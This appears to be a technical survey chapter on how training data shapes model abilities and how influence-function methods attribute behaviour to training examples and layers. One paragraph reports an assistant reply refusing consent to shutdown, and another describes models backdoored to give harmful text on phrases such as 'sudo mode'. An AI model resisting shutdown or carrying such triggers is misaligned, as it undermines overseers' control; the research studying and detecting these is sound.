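### Which data produce in-context learning?

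Induction heads are useful only if the text contains repeating patterns. *In-context learning* is the more general ability to pick up a new pattern from examples in the prompt, without changing the weights. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) investigated which properties of the training data produce this ability.

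Researchers trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence had eight images with their labels, then a ninth image for the model to label. In *bursty* sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times, so the model could copy its label from the context. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could instead memorise it in its weights. Both strategies gave the right answer, and the loss did not favour either.

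Two tests separated the strategies. One used characters that were absent from training and had randomly assigned labels, which only the context could supply. The other used familiar characters that did not appear earlier in the sequence, so the model had to rely on its weights. Several changes to the training data increased learning from context:

- a larger share of bursty sequences
- more kinds of character, each of which therefore appeared less often
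- several possible labels for each character, with one label used consistently within a sequence
- more variation between images of the same character.

The first, second and fourth changes also reduced memorisation. Greater variation apparently hurt memorisation more than the other strategy, although it makes characters harder to recognise and so might be expected to hurt both. With 1,600 kinds of character, the model memorised labels more slowly than with fewer kinds, even after the same number of exposures to each. Seeing each character less often therefore can't fully explain the effect of rarity.

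In these experiments, models learned one strategy at the expense of the other, and some that had learned to use the context later lost the ability as they memorised more labels. Language models have both abilities. Chan and colleagues could produce both in one model by making some characters much more common than others, with the probability of the character ranked $x$ given by

$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}$$

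When $\alpha$ was 0, all 12,800 kinds were equally common and the model learned only from context. As $\alpha$ rose, it memorised more of the common characters and relied less on the context. At $\alpha = 1$, which is close to the distribution of words in natural languages, it did both well. The ten most common kinds would then make up about 29% of the images, while the model could still use the context for the thousands of rare ones. The best value may differ for other models and training schedules.

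The ability to learn from context depended on the architecture as well as on these properties of the data. Recurrent networks with the same depth and number of weights, trained on such data, never did better than chance at learning from context, even after a search over training settings.

Chan and colleagues measured what the models could do but did not identify which components were responsible. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) cites later work that connects abilities to components. In a model of induction-head formation with only three parameters, the same data properties made learning possible, and in single-layer transformers, burstiness made selective attention emerge sooner. Data properties can thus strongly affect whether a network develops a role, but, as in the two-weight example, they do not determine which part performs it.

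### One set of weights, two roles

In the networks so far, each part has its own weights, so it is natural to think of a role as something the weights have. Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026), in *One Model, Two Roles*, tested a network that uses the same weights for two kinds of step. It solves Sudoku puzzles or finds paths through mazes by repeatedly updating two internal states, L and H, with one four-layer transformer $f$:

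$$z_L \leftarrow f(z_L+z_H+x;\,\theta) \qquad\qquad z_H \leftarrow f(z_H+z_L;\,\theta)$$

Both updates use the same weights $\theta$. The only built-in difference is that the puzzle $x$ enters the L-update and not the H-update.

Shen and colleagues used the network's output layer to decode both states after every update. The H state always gave a complete solution, even when it was wrong. The L state left some cells undecided, and these cells changed from step to step. The training loss applied only to the H state, so the blanks might have appeared because the output layer wasn't trained to decode the L state. But when both updates received the puzzle as input, the L state no longer had visible blanks, although the loss still applied only to H. The difference in input therefore seems to have separated the roles.

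The researchers also tested other ways of signalling to the network which state it was updating. The table gives the percentage of Sudoku puzzles solved, averaged over five seeds.

| Version of the network | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Puzzle enters L-updates only | 60.0 |
| Puzzle enters H-updates only | 58.7 |
| Puzzle enters both | 52.1 |
| Puzzle enters both, with an extra token marking the type of update | 58.2 |
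| Puzzle enters both, with a marker added to every token's vector | 50.9 |
| One state instead of two, with the puzzle entering at some steps | 51.1 |

An extra token recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the two updates do not have to differ in their puzzle input. Adding the marker to every vector did not help, even though it distinguished the two updates just as completely. Shen and colleagues think this is because attention can read a separate token, whereas the added marker is mixed with the contents of every cell. The evidence is weaker for mazes, where only one of the 12 comparisons between unequal and equal inputs remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

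The two updates also used attention differently. L-updates attended more to nearby cells, which in Sudoku means those in the same row, column or box. When the researchers forced every L-update to spread its attention evenly over the grid, the share of Sudoku puzzles solved fell from 55.2% to zero. Doing the same to every H-update except the last in each cycle reduced it to 36.9%. The comparison is slightly unfair, because they left the last H-update alone to avoid interfering directly with the answer, but the results still show that the L-updates depended on selective attention.

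These two roles depend on both the weights and the input they receive at a particular step. The same weights perform both roles, so the weights alone can't determine the role. Position in the computation isn't enough either, because the untrained weights occupied the same positions without having these roles. Something similar may be true of ordinary transformers, since when Lad and colleagues moved MLPs by one layer, some behaved more like the MLPs they replaced.

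Shared weights also make it harder to link a role to training data. The gradient for $\theta$ is the sum of one term from the last L-update and another from the last H-update, so each puzzle adjusts the same weights for both roles. With separate weights, one could block an example's gradient from reaching a chosen part of the network, although the example would still change the other parts and therefore the input to the chosen part.

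### What recurs across seeds

When a network is trained again from a different random start, a given role will not reliably fall to the same head or neuron within a layer. An attention sublayer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping the starting weights of heads 2 and 6 would swap their final roles and leave the model's behaviour the same. The data therefore cannot determine whether head 2 or head 6 becomes an induction head. Neurons within a layer are interchangeable in the same way, and *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) notes that corresponding neurons in two runs might have entirely different roles.

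A layer's overall representation can be much more stable across training runs than its individual neurons. Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks on a toy problem from different starting weights. The networks' most active neurons behaved quite differently, but the main directions in the two layers were almost identical after alignment. In a larger network trained on CIFAR10, keeping only 25 of the directions shared by two runs gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping all 512 neurons of a layer. The networks had therefore learned much of the same useful information but distributed it differently among their neurons.

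Baldock and colleagues found that prediction depth, the depth at which a network settles on an answer, was also consistent across seeds. An image with a high prediction depth in one network tended to have a high depth in others, including networks of a different design. The agreement was stronger between two convolutional networks than between a convolutional network and one without convolutions. Among 25 networks trained on the same images, the later one network settled on its answer for an image, the more the others tended to disagree about the image's class.

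Shen and colleagues found the split between a complete H state and a partly undecided L state in all five seeds on both tasks. The states' effects on each other were less consistent. On Sudoku, holding the H state fixed made the L state change less in all three seeds they tested. Holding the L state fixed made the H state change slightly less in two seeds, but in the third, the number of changes per puzzle rose from 258 to 2,349. Two networks can therefore develop the same visible division of roles and still respond very differently when one state is held fixed.

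## How is a model's behaviour traced to its training data, and can the answer be trusted?

Chan and colleagues could connect properties of the training data to an ability because they trained a new model on each version of the data. The same approach works for a single training example. Let $\theta(D)$ be the weights that training produces from a dataset $D$, and let $m$ be a measurement of the trained model, such as its loss on one test question. Researchers call the test question the *query*. The *leave-one-out* effect of example $z_k$ is

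$$\Delta_k = m\big(\theta(D\setminus z_k)\big) - m\big(\theta(D)\big)$$

When $m$ is a loss, a positive effect means the example helped, because the model does worse on the query without it. Scoring every image in a set of 50,000 this way would take 50,000 retrainings, so attribution methods estimate the results instead.

### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions come from statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them into deep learning in 2017. The idea is to reduce an example's weight gradually instead of removing it all at once. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on example $i$ of $N$, and add a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of the loss on example $k$ to the average:

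$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell_k(\theta)$$

Setting $\varepsilon$ to $-1/N$ cancels the example exactly. The gradient is zero at a minimum, and it has to stay zero as $\varepsilon$ changes. Differentiating that condition at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla\ell_k = 0 \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell_k$$

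where the *Hessian* $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Multiplying by $-1/N$ gives the predicted shift in the weights, and multiplying that by the gradient of $m$ gives the predicted change in the measurement:

$$\Delta_k \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla m^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_k$$

The training gradient $\nabla\ell_k$ is the example's remaining pull on the trained weights. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a movement of the weights, which is small where the loss curves steeply, because the other examples hold the weights in place, and much larger in flat directions. The query gradient $\nabla m$ measures how much the movement affects the query, so an example with a strong pull can still have no influence on a query that does not depend on the weights it moves.

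Suppose the whole model is one number $\theta$, the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$. Training gives the mean, 4. The gradient for the example 10 is $4-10=-6$ and the Hessian is 1, so the predicted shift from removing it is $-6/4=-1.5$, to 2.5. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2. The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of all four examples, including the one removed. With $N$ examples, the estimated shift is $(N-1)/N$ of the true one, so this error would be negligible with a million examples.

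If the query is the loss on a new value of 5, the formula makes a further error because it assumes a constant slope, while the loss gets steeper as $\theta$ moves away from 5. The query gradient is $4-5=-1$, so the formula predicts that the loss will rise by 1.5. It actually rises by 4, from 0.5 to 4.5.

### Making it affordable

The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million weights, so its Hessian would have about $1.5\times10^{16}$ entries, making it too large to store, let alone invert. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that the traditional alternative can take thousands of steps, each requiring about as much computation as a gradient, and that the method also needs a gradient for every training example under consideration.

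*TracIn* (Pruthi et al., 2020) does not use the Hessian. A training step on example $k$ moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla\ell_k$, where $\eta$ is the step size, which changes the query's loss $m$ by about $-\eta\,\nabla m^\top\nabla\ell_k$. TracIn adds up these products over several saved versions of the model.

*EK-FAC* keeps an approximate Hessian. In a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, an example's gradient is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the gradient at its output. EK-FAC summarises each kind of vector in its own matrix, combines the two matrices, and then measures the curvature again along the directions they define. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces the Hessian's $10^{12}$ entries to about three million. Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion weights, but only to the weights in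 the MLPs.

The researchers applied the influence calculation, for instance, to an AI assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential text they found was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply. However, the calculation used the pretrained model, whereas the assistant had been fine-tuned, and the researchers searched only a fraction of the training text.

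*TRAK* (2023) instead shrinks the gradients by multiplying each one by a random matrix, which roughly preserves the dot products between them. It then treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) reduced each of GPT-2's gradients to 2,048 numbers this way.

The most faithful approach, *unrolled differentiation*, follows an example's effect through the training run itself. Let $s_t$ be the predicted shift in the weights at step $t$ if the example were missing. When every step uses the whole dataset,

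$$s_{t+1} = (I-\eta H_t)\,s_t + \frac{\eta}{N}\nabla\ell_k(\theta_t)$$

The last term is the push that the training example would have given at this step, and the bracket shows how the step changes the effect of earlier pushes. In the four-number example, starting from $\theta=0$ with a step size of ½, the predicted shift from removing 10 is −1.25 after one step and −1.69 after three. It then settles at −1.5, the same value that the influence function gives.

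*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) does this calculation backwards, from the query to the first training step, so one pass gives the effect of every example on that query. The result is exact for very small changes in the examples' weights. But each query needs its own pass, and training has to be *smooth*, meaning that a slight change in an example's weight must not change the gradients wildly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the method then cannot measure the effect of the data used in those steps.

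| Method | What it leaves out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | How later training amplifies or undoes an example's push | Gradients for every training example at several checkpoints |
| EK-FAC | Interactions between layers, and some of the curvature within each | Estimating the curvature, then a gradient for every training example |
| TRAK | Most of each gradient, and nonlinear effects of the weights | Gradients for every training example and query, in several models |
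| MAGIC | Effects that are not proportional to the change in the data | Three to five times the cost of training, for each query |

MAGIC takes less computation than TRAK or EK-FAC to explain a single prediction of a small model. In Ilyas and Engstrom's CIFAR10 test, MAGIC took 15 minutes on one graphics processor for a single query, while TRAK and EK-FAC took at least 20 times as long. For thousands of queries, MAGIC takes more computation than the other two, because TRAK and EK-FAC can reuse most of their computation from one query to the next.

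### Checking against retraining

The usual test of these methods is the *linear datamodeling score*, or LDS. It measures how well a method predicts the results of retraining on different parts of the data:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure its loss on the query.
3. Predict each of those losses by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset, or of those left out.
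4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, then average it over many queries.

A score of 1 means that the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. A method can score 1 even if its predicted values are wrong. For example, removing 1, 2, 3 or 10 from the four numbers gives true means of 5, 4.67, 4.33 and 2, while the influence function predicts 4.75, 4.5, 4.25 and 2.5. The predictions are in the right order, so the rank correlation is 1.

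The test takes a lot of computation. Vary and colleagues trained image classifiers 12,000 times, with 40 seeds for each of 300 subsets, and fine-tuned GPT-2 8,000 times. A check that needs less computation is to remove the examples that a method ranks highest, retrain, and compare the result with retraining after random removals. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes both tests for GPT-2. They measure different things, since a method may correctly find the few most important examples and still rank random subsets badly.

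### What the formula estimates in a deep network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, but neither is true of deep networks. The Hessian may also have no inverse, so researchers add a small constant to its diagonal. This is called *damping*, and it limits how far the weights can move in flat directions.

As a result, influence functions often match leave-one-out retraining poorly. In 2022, Bae and colleagues argued that these functions instead approximate the *proximal Bregman response function*. This is roughly the result of starting from the trained weights and making the model fit the example less well, while penalising changes to the weights and to the model's other predictions. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that this quantity remains meaningful even where agreement with leave-one-out retraining fails.

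Influence functions estimate the effect of a small change to the finished model, not how training would have gone without a given example. Grosse and colleagues therefore expect them to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits. If a training text helped an induction head to form early on, the finished model might no longer depend on that text, and its influence score could be close to zero.

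Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) interpret influence functions more favourably in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. They proved that unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function as training continues, as it did in the example with four numbers, even if the loss has many minima. The proof allows for an extra component in flat directions, and it requires that step sizes shrink in a certain way and that training settles quickly enough near a minimum. On a small regression task, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 90% late in training. This makes influence functions easier to justify for networks trained to convergence, but training of large language models often stops well before that.

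### Examples that can replace each other

Suppose two training documents state the same obscure fact and either is enough for the model to learn it. Removing only one changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, but removing both makes the model lose the fact. Anyone who added up the two scores would wrongly conclude that neither document mattered.

Better individual scores cannot fully solve this. If the documents' scores are $a$ and $b$, correct predictions require $a=0$, $b=0$ and $a+b=1$, which cannot all hold. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that individual scores do not preserve all the joint effects of examples, and that the LDS tests only sums of such scores. In its retraining experiments on groups of training data, the rank correlation between linear predictions and actual results was only 0.34 in one setting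 and 0.03 in another. Those experiments used only 8 or 12 groups, so they show that additive scores can fail badly but do not establish how often.

One partial remedy is to score an example by its average effect over random subsets of the data, much as Shapley values do for the parts of a network. If a document has one duplicate and each subset contains half the data, the duplicate is missing about half the time, so each copy scores about ½. The two scores correctly add up to the effect of removing both copies, but each is wrong about the effect of removing one. With 20 copies, the other 19 are all missing from only about one subset in 500,000, so the scores are practically zero again. Web text repeats common facts far more than 20 times.

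*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) also reports that attribution methods perform worse on language models because of redundancy. Scoring each document's tokens individually and combining the highest scores improved attribution, but each document still gets a single score.

The LDS can also fail to reveal the problem when data is removed at random. If a test removes a random 1% of the data, two given documents are both removed in about one in 10,000 subsets. A method could therefore score almost perfectly on such a test and still wrongly predict the effect of deleting every copy of a fact.

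### The same data with a different seed

Training twice on the same data gives different models, so an example's leave-one-out effect also depends on chance. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that initial weights and batch composition changed even the effects measured by retraining. According to *f-INE* (2025), influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all gave inconsistent results when the researchers shuffled the data.

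*dattri* (2024), which documents a software library for attribution, gives a more reassuring result. Most methods' LDS values varied little across five seeds on two small image classifiers. But each value is an average, which can stay the same even when the examples a method ranks highest for a particular query change.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset has a tiny effect compared with the differences between training runs. If the removal changes the average loss by a hundredth of the standard deviation between runs, detecting the change at two standard errors takes about 80,000 runs with the example and as many without it. A method could therefore predict the average change correctly and still poorly match the difference between any single pair of runs.

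One proposal is to predict how an example changes the whole distribution of possible models. In a small regression problem, one example changed the average prediction the most, while another had only a modest effect on the average but greatly reduced the variation between training runs. A method that estimates only the average effect would underrate the second example. On images of handwritten digits, influence functions also correctly identified examples whose removal made the results vary less.

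Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix the initial weights and the order of the data, then predict how that run would have changed. This removes the noise from the test and suits questions about one existing model. It is less useful for deciding whether an example usually teaches a certain behaviour, unless one repeats the analysis for several seeds and averages the results.

Seed noise also lowers the LDS. If $\lambda$ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets, and the test averages $R$ seeds per subset, Vary and colleagues show that the expected correlation is

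$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation without seed noise. For the image classifier ResNet-9 they estimated $\lambda$ at 3.43, so even a perfect method would score only about 0.77 with five seeds and 0.48 with one. For GPT-2, $\lambda$ was 0.39 and the limit with five seeds is about 0.96. The formula strictly applies to ordinary correlation, but it is close to the rank correlation in these tests. Low scores on ResNet-9 may thus owe a good deal to noise, while low scores on GPT-2 mostly reflect the methods.

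### Li and colleagues' negative results

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with LoRA and tried to trace the models' answers to the fine-tuning data. They tested two approximations of influence functions, a plain comparison of gradients, and *representation similarity*, which looks for training examples whose activations resemble the query's.

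The first task was to find harmful training examples among harmless ones after the model gave a harmful answer. The second was to match a query to training examples of the same class, such as sentences expressing the same emotion. For the third, the researchers had trained the model to respond with harmful text to backdoor phrases such as "sudo mode", and the task was to find training examples with the same phrase. The table shows how often, for Llama, each method's top-ranked example was of the expected kind.

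| Task | Three gradient-based methods (%) | Representation similarity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, half of the data | 92.5–95.0 | 97.5 |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1–7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions, five classes | 26.7–33.2 | 88.5 |
| Changes to sentences, ten classes | 14.0–39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic, ten classes | 98.0–99.0 | 100 |
| Backdoors, one phrase | 72.0–73.0 | 100 |
| Backdoors, five phrases | 26.0–42.6 | 100 |

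The gradient-based methods did no better than picking at random when 8% of the data was harmful. Mistral's results were similar, though the failures on that task were somewhat less extreme.

These results are bad for anyone who wants to find suspicious training data. They are weaker evidence about influence, because an example counted as correct if it belonged to the expected category, whether or not removing it would have changed the answer. Fine-tuning on 20 harmful examples raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 0.24% to 90.95%. If removing any one of them would have barely changed that rate, a method that perfectly predicted the effect of retraining without it would score each example near zero, and could fail this test too. Representation similarity could pass by matching examples by topic.

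Li and colleagues retrained the models on small sets of examples that each method had ranked highest. The sets chosen by representation similarity gave better results on emotions and sentence changes, with little difference on arithmetic. This test shows which examples are good to train on, not which ones produced an answer. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) notes that the examples that most influenced a model in the past may not be the best ones to train it on next.

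They offer three explanations for the failures.

- The approximations of the inverse Hessian are inaccurate. With damping, the inverse may be close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which reduces the method to comparing gradients.
- It is unclear when fine-tuning has converged, and the gradients near the end of training are unstable.
- Influence functions measure changes in weights, which may not correspond to changes in behaviour.

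The first explanation fits the data, since one of the approximations scored almost the same as the plain gradient comparison on most tasks. But the mathematical argument for it is incomplete. Li and colleagues assume that the Hessian has curvature in only a few directions, but the approximation is accurate only if that curvature is also small compared with the damping. In a direction with a curvature of 1 and damping of 0.1, the true inverse is about 0.9, while the approximation gives 10.

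The third is less convincing. Li and colleagues observed that fine-tuning on harmful and on harmless data moved the weights the same distance, 0.13, although only the harmful data made the model unsafe. The two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, so their weights had moved in roughly perpendicular directions. Distance alone cannot distinguish these changes, but influence functions also account for direction, because they multiply the change in weights by the query gradient.

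Ilyas and Engstrom's results also count against the third explanation. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B with LoRA and removed random sets of 1% of the data. TRAK and EK-FAC predicted the effects of these removals no better than chance, while MAGIC, which calculates influence exactly and does not assume convergence, had an LDS of 0.97. The model and tasks differed from Li and colleagues', but the results suggest that the problem lies in the approximations and the assumption of convergence, and that influence is still a useful idea for language models.

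### How close the best methods come to retraining

The strongest results come from small models or from fine-tuning. In the table, the MAGIC results use a fixed seed, while the EK-FAC result averages over five seeds.

| Model and training | Method | Data removed | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, trained from scratch on CIFAR10 (Ilyas and Engstrom) | MAGIC | 1% | 0.96 |
| ResNet-9, trained from scratch on CIFAR10 (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*) | MAGIC | 1% | 0.91 |
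| The same | MAGIC | 5% | 0.78 |
| Language model with 92 million weights, fine-tuned on children's stories (Chen and colleagues) | MAGIC | 1% or 5% | Above 0.99 |
| GPT-2 with 124 million weights, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text (Vary and colleagues) | EK-FAC, averaged over ten models | 50% | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned with LoRA (Ilyas and Engstrom) | MAGIC | 1% | 0.97 |

A rank correlation of 0.46 means the predictions account for only about a fifth of the variation in the subsets' ranks. Correcting for seed noise would raise the correlation to about 0.48, so seed noise explains little of the gap between the predicted and actual ranks.

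The table overstates MAGIC's advantage, though. Its predictions become less accurate as more data is removed, and Ilyas and Engstrom tested removals of up to 20%, whereas EK-FAC was tested on removing half. On the same fixed-seed ResNet-9 runs as MAGIC, the best older method scored only 0.25, but it was designed to predict an average over seeds. Runs vary so much between seeds that even a perfect prediction of the average could do poorly on a single seed.

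MAGIC's main practical problem is that it needs a separate pass for every query. Chen and colleagues found that one pass can measure the effects on a weighted combination of queries, and they estimated the effects on each query from these combinations. With 100 passes for 500 queries and 1% of the data removed, their best method scored 0.45 on ResNet-9 and 0.55 on the story model. Cutting the number of passes by four-fifths lost about half the accuracy.

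Gemma-2B, the largest model tested, has about two billion weights, but LoRA trained only a small addition to them. The results for GPT-2 and the story model also cover only fine-tuning, so they do not show whether any method can predict the effect of removing documents from a language model's original training data. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) retrained small language models from scratch to check its rankings, but for only four test samples.

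For larger models, researchers use substitutes for retraining. *LoRIF* (2026) had another language model rate how relevant the top-ranked training example was to each query, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.04 for a model with seven billion weights and 2.91 for one with 70 billion, better than the 2.49 and 2.24 for an earlier method. But a relevant example may have had little influence on the model, particularly if thousands of similar examples could have taken its place. Grosse and colleagues checked their EK-FAC estimates against the proximal Bregman response function, but left open how well that function captures what happens in training.

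## Can training data be tied to a particular layer or component?

An influence score estimates how much a training document affected a model's answer, but it doesn't identify which layers' weights account for the effect. Splitting the score by layer requires only one more assumption, which EK-FAC already makes.

### Turning influence into a sum over layers

The influence function multiplies the query's gradient, the inverse Hessian and the training example's gradient. Each gradient has one entry per weight, so it divides easily into one piece per layer. The Hessian does not, because some of its entries describe how the slope for a weight in layer 3 changes when a weight in layer 12 moves. Setting these cross terms to zero makes the Hessian *block-diagonal*, with one square block per layer and zeros everywhere else. Inverting such a matrix only requires inverting each block, so the influence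 becomes a sum:

$$\Delta_k \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \nabla_j m^\top (H_j+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla_j \ell_k$$

Here $\nabla_j$ is the gradient with respect to the weights of layer $j$ alone, $H_j$ is that layer's block and $\lambda$ is the damping. Each term is one layer's share of the influence.

The cross terms can matter, though. Take a model with one weight in each of two layers and this Hessian:

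$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose a training example has a gradient of 1 for the second weight and 0 for the first, while the query has a gradient of 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Both terms of the sum are then zero. The full formula, without damping, gives $-2.22/N$, because removing the example moves the second weight and the first then moves to compensate. Yosinski and colleagues found that layers trained together adapt to each other when they froze the lower half of an image classifier, so the cross terms in a real network are unlikely to be negligible.

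### Layer profiles in a large model

Grosse and colleagues used this sum to find where influence was concentrated in their 52-billion-weight model, whose layers they grouped into nine blocks. Averaged over 50 queries and the 500 most influential texts for each, influence was spread almost evenly from the lowest block to the highest. Individual queries had more distinctive distributions across the blocks.

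| Kind of query | Example | Where the influence was concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Famous quotation | The opening of *Anna Karenina* | Upper layers |
| Simple fact | "Inflation is often measured using" | Upper layers |
| Mathematics and programming | A word problem, a search algorithm | Middle layers |
| Translation | English to Mandarin | Middle layers |
| Role-play | Replies by an AI assistant about its own situation | Mostly middle layers, with some in the lower and upper ones |

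A model with 810 million weights had roughly similar profiles, but less consistently.

Grosse and colleagues also ranked texts using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. For the inflation query, which the model completed with "the Consumer Price Index", the top texts for the lower and upper thirds both contained that phrase. The top text for the middle third lacked the phrase and discussed the trade deficit, personal income and consumer confidence. They conclude that the middle layers are involved in the most abstract generalisation, and see this as consistent with Meng and colleagues' evidence that models keep facts in their middle layers.

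The agreement is only partial. For simple factual queries, including the one about inflation, most of the influence was in the upper layers, whereas Meng and colleagues' tracing effects peaked about a third of the way through GPT-2 XL. The evidence that middle layers generalise more abstractly comes from the researchers' reading of a few of the most influential texts. The researchers calculated influence for the MLP weights only, so a text that mainly changed attention heads would not appear in any layer's share.

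### Why a share of influence is not a role

The query gradient measures how the answer would change if a layer's weights moved slightly, not what the layer contributes now. The profiles therefore don't show where the model stores quotations or does arithmetic. Hase and colleagues' editing experiments illustrate the difference, because changing the weights of nearly any layer could override a fact, regardless of where tracing had located it.

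The two-weight network that computes $w_2w_1x$ shows the problem exactly. Its final weights were 0.79 and 1.27 or the reverse, depending on where it started, but the function was the same either way. If the training data had left some error, so that the gradients were not zero, each weight's gradient would have the other weight as a factor. Comparing gradients by multiplying them, as TracIn does, would then give the first layer 72% of the influence in one network and 28% in the other. Dividing each layer's product by that layer's curvature, without damping, would give the first layer 50% in both. The share therefore depends on the starting weights and on how the method treats curvature, even though both layers only multiply their input by a weight.

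### Which layers should attribution use?

Calculating gradients for every layer of a large model is expensive, so many researchers use only some of them. Much early work used just the last layer. In 2022, Yeh and colleagues argued for the other end of the network, the word embeddings. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, describe the argument, which concerns *cancellation*. If training examples push a weight in opposite directions, the weight hardly moves, yet each push may be large enough to produce a high influence score. For a set of weights $W$ that training moves by $\Delta W$, the measure of cancellation is

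$$C(W)=\frac{\sum_k \lVert\nabla_W \ell_k\rVert}{\lVert\Delta W\rVert}$$

It is low when most examples push the same way. Word embeddings had little cancellation, so Yeh and colleagues considered their scores more trustworthy.

Vitel and Chhabra tested this advice by checking which layers' scores best identified bad training data. They used eight datasets from GLUE, a collection of language tasks such as recognising paraphrases and judging sentiment. They took up to 4,500 training examples from each dataset and flipped 20% of the labels. They then fine-tuned four models with LoRA and scored the examples using one group of weights at a time: the embeddings, each quarter of the attention layers, or the classification head. For each group, they removed the 30% of examples with the lowest scores, retrained from the same starting point and measured accuracy on new examples. They repeated everything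 with ten random seeds.

The paper compares TracIn with two other methods. *DataInf* approximates an influence function for models fine-tuned with LoRA, and the *cosine* method compares the directions of two gradients and ignores their lengths. A setting's win rate in the table is the proportion of its comparisons with other settings that it won.

| Model | Attention layers | Best results when averaging scores |
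|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 24 | DataInf on layers 18–23 (win rate 0.70) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | DataInf on layers 4–7 (0.64), no better than removing examples at random (0.64) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28 | Cosine on layers 7–13, and DataInf on layers 0–6 and 7–13 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | DataInf on layers 8–15 (0.71) and 0–7 (0.69) |

For Mistral, the best layers gave accuracies 10 to 15% higher than the worst, usually the classification head. Cancellation predicted accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.3 and 0.3 across the groups of layers in three of the models. Vitel and Chhabra recommend the middle attention layers, but their results clearly support this only for Qwen and Mistral, where early layers also did well. For RoBERTa, the embeddings were among the best weights to use with TracIn. This fits Yeh and colleagues' conclusion, which came from one influence method and smaller models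 such as RoBERTa.

The ranking of layers also depended on how the researchers combined the scores. Instead of averaging, they had each layer and validation example vote for the training examples that seemed least helpful. On Mistral, this moved TracIn's classification-head scores from 12th place to joint first. The change is not due to voting alone, because this method also ignored validation examples that the model had answered wrongly. Still, the result makes it hard to claim that the head's gradients contain little information about bad labels.

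Vitel and Chhabra's experiment can't show where a model learned its task. They kept the embeddings frozen during fine-tuning and calculated gradients for them only afterwards. The mislabelled examples therefore never changed the embeddings, but the embeddings' gradients could still help to find those examples, because a layer's gradient depends on the whole network's error.

### Using influence to grade layers

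Askari, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *LAYERIF*, treat layerwise influence as a measure of how well each layer has been trained. They calculate every training example's influence on validation loss through one layer, then add up the positive scores:

$$S_j=\sum_{k:\,I_j(z_k)>0} I_j(z_k)$$

The same model's layers scored differently on different datasets, which the researchers interpret as evidence that layers specialise. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, they used the scores to decide how many LoRA experts to add to each layer and how many weights to prune from it. Average accuracy was higher than with the best alternative method, by 1.61% for adding experts and 0.90% for pruning.

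It is unclear what a low score means. Askari and colleagues say in one place that it indicates a stable, well-trained layer, but elsewhere that they prune layers with low influence more heavily to protect the better-trained ones. They also describe examples with positive scores as harmful, but their formula omits the minus sign in the standard derivation, and without it those examples would be helpful. The scores may be useful for allocating experts or pruning, but that doesn't establish whether a layer has been trained well or badly, or what it does.

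### Attribution for one attention head

A more promising approach is to start with a component whose function is already known. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) modifies the influence calculation to do this for induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, and for the previous-token heads they depend on.

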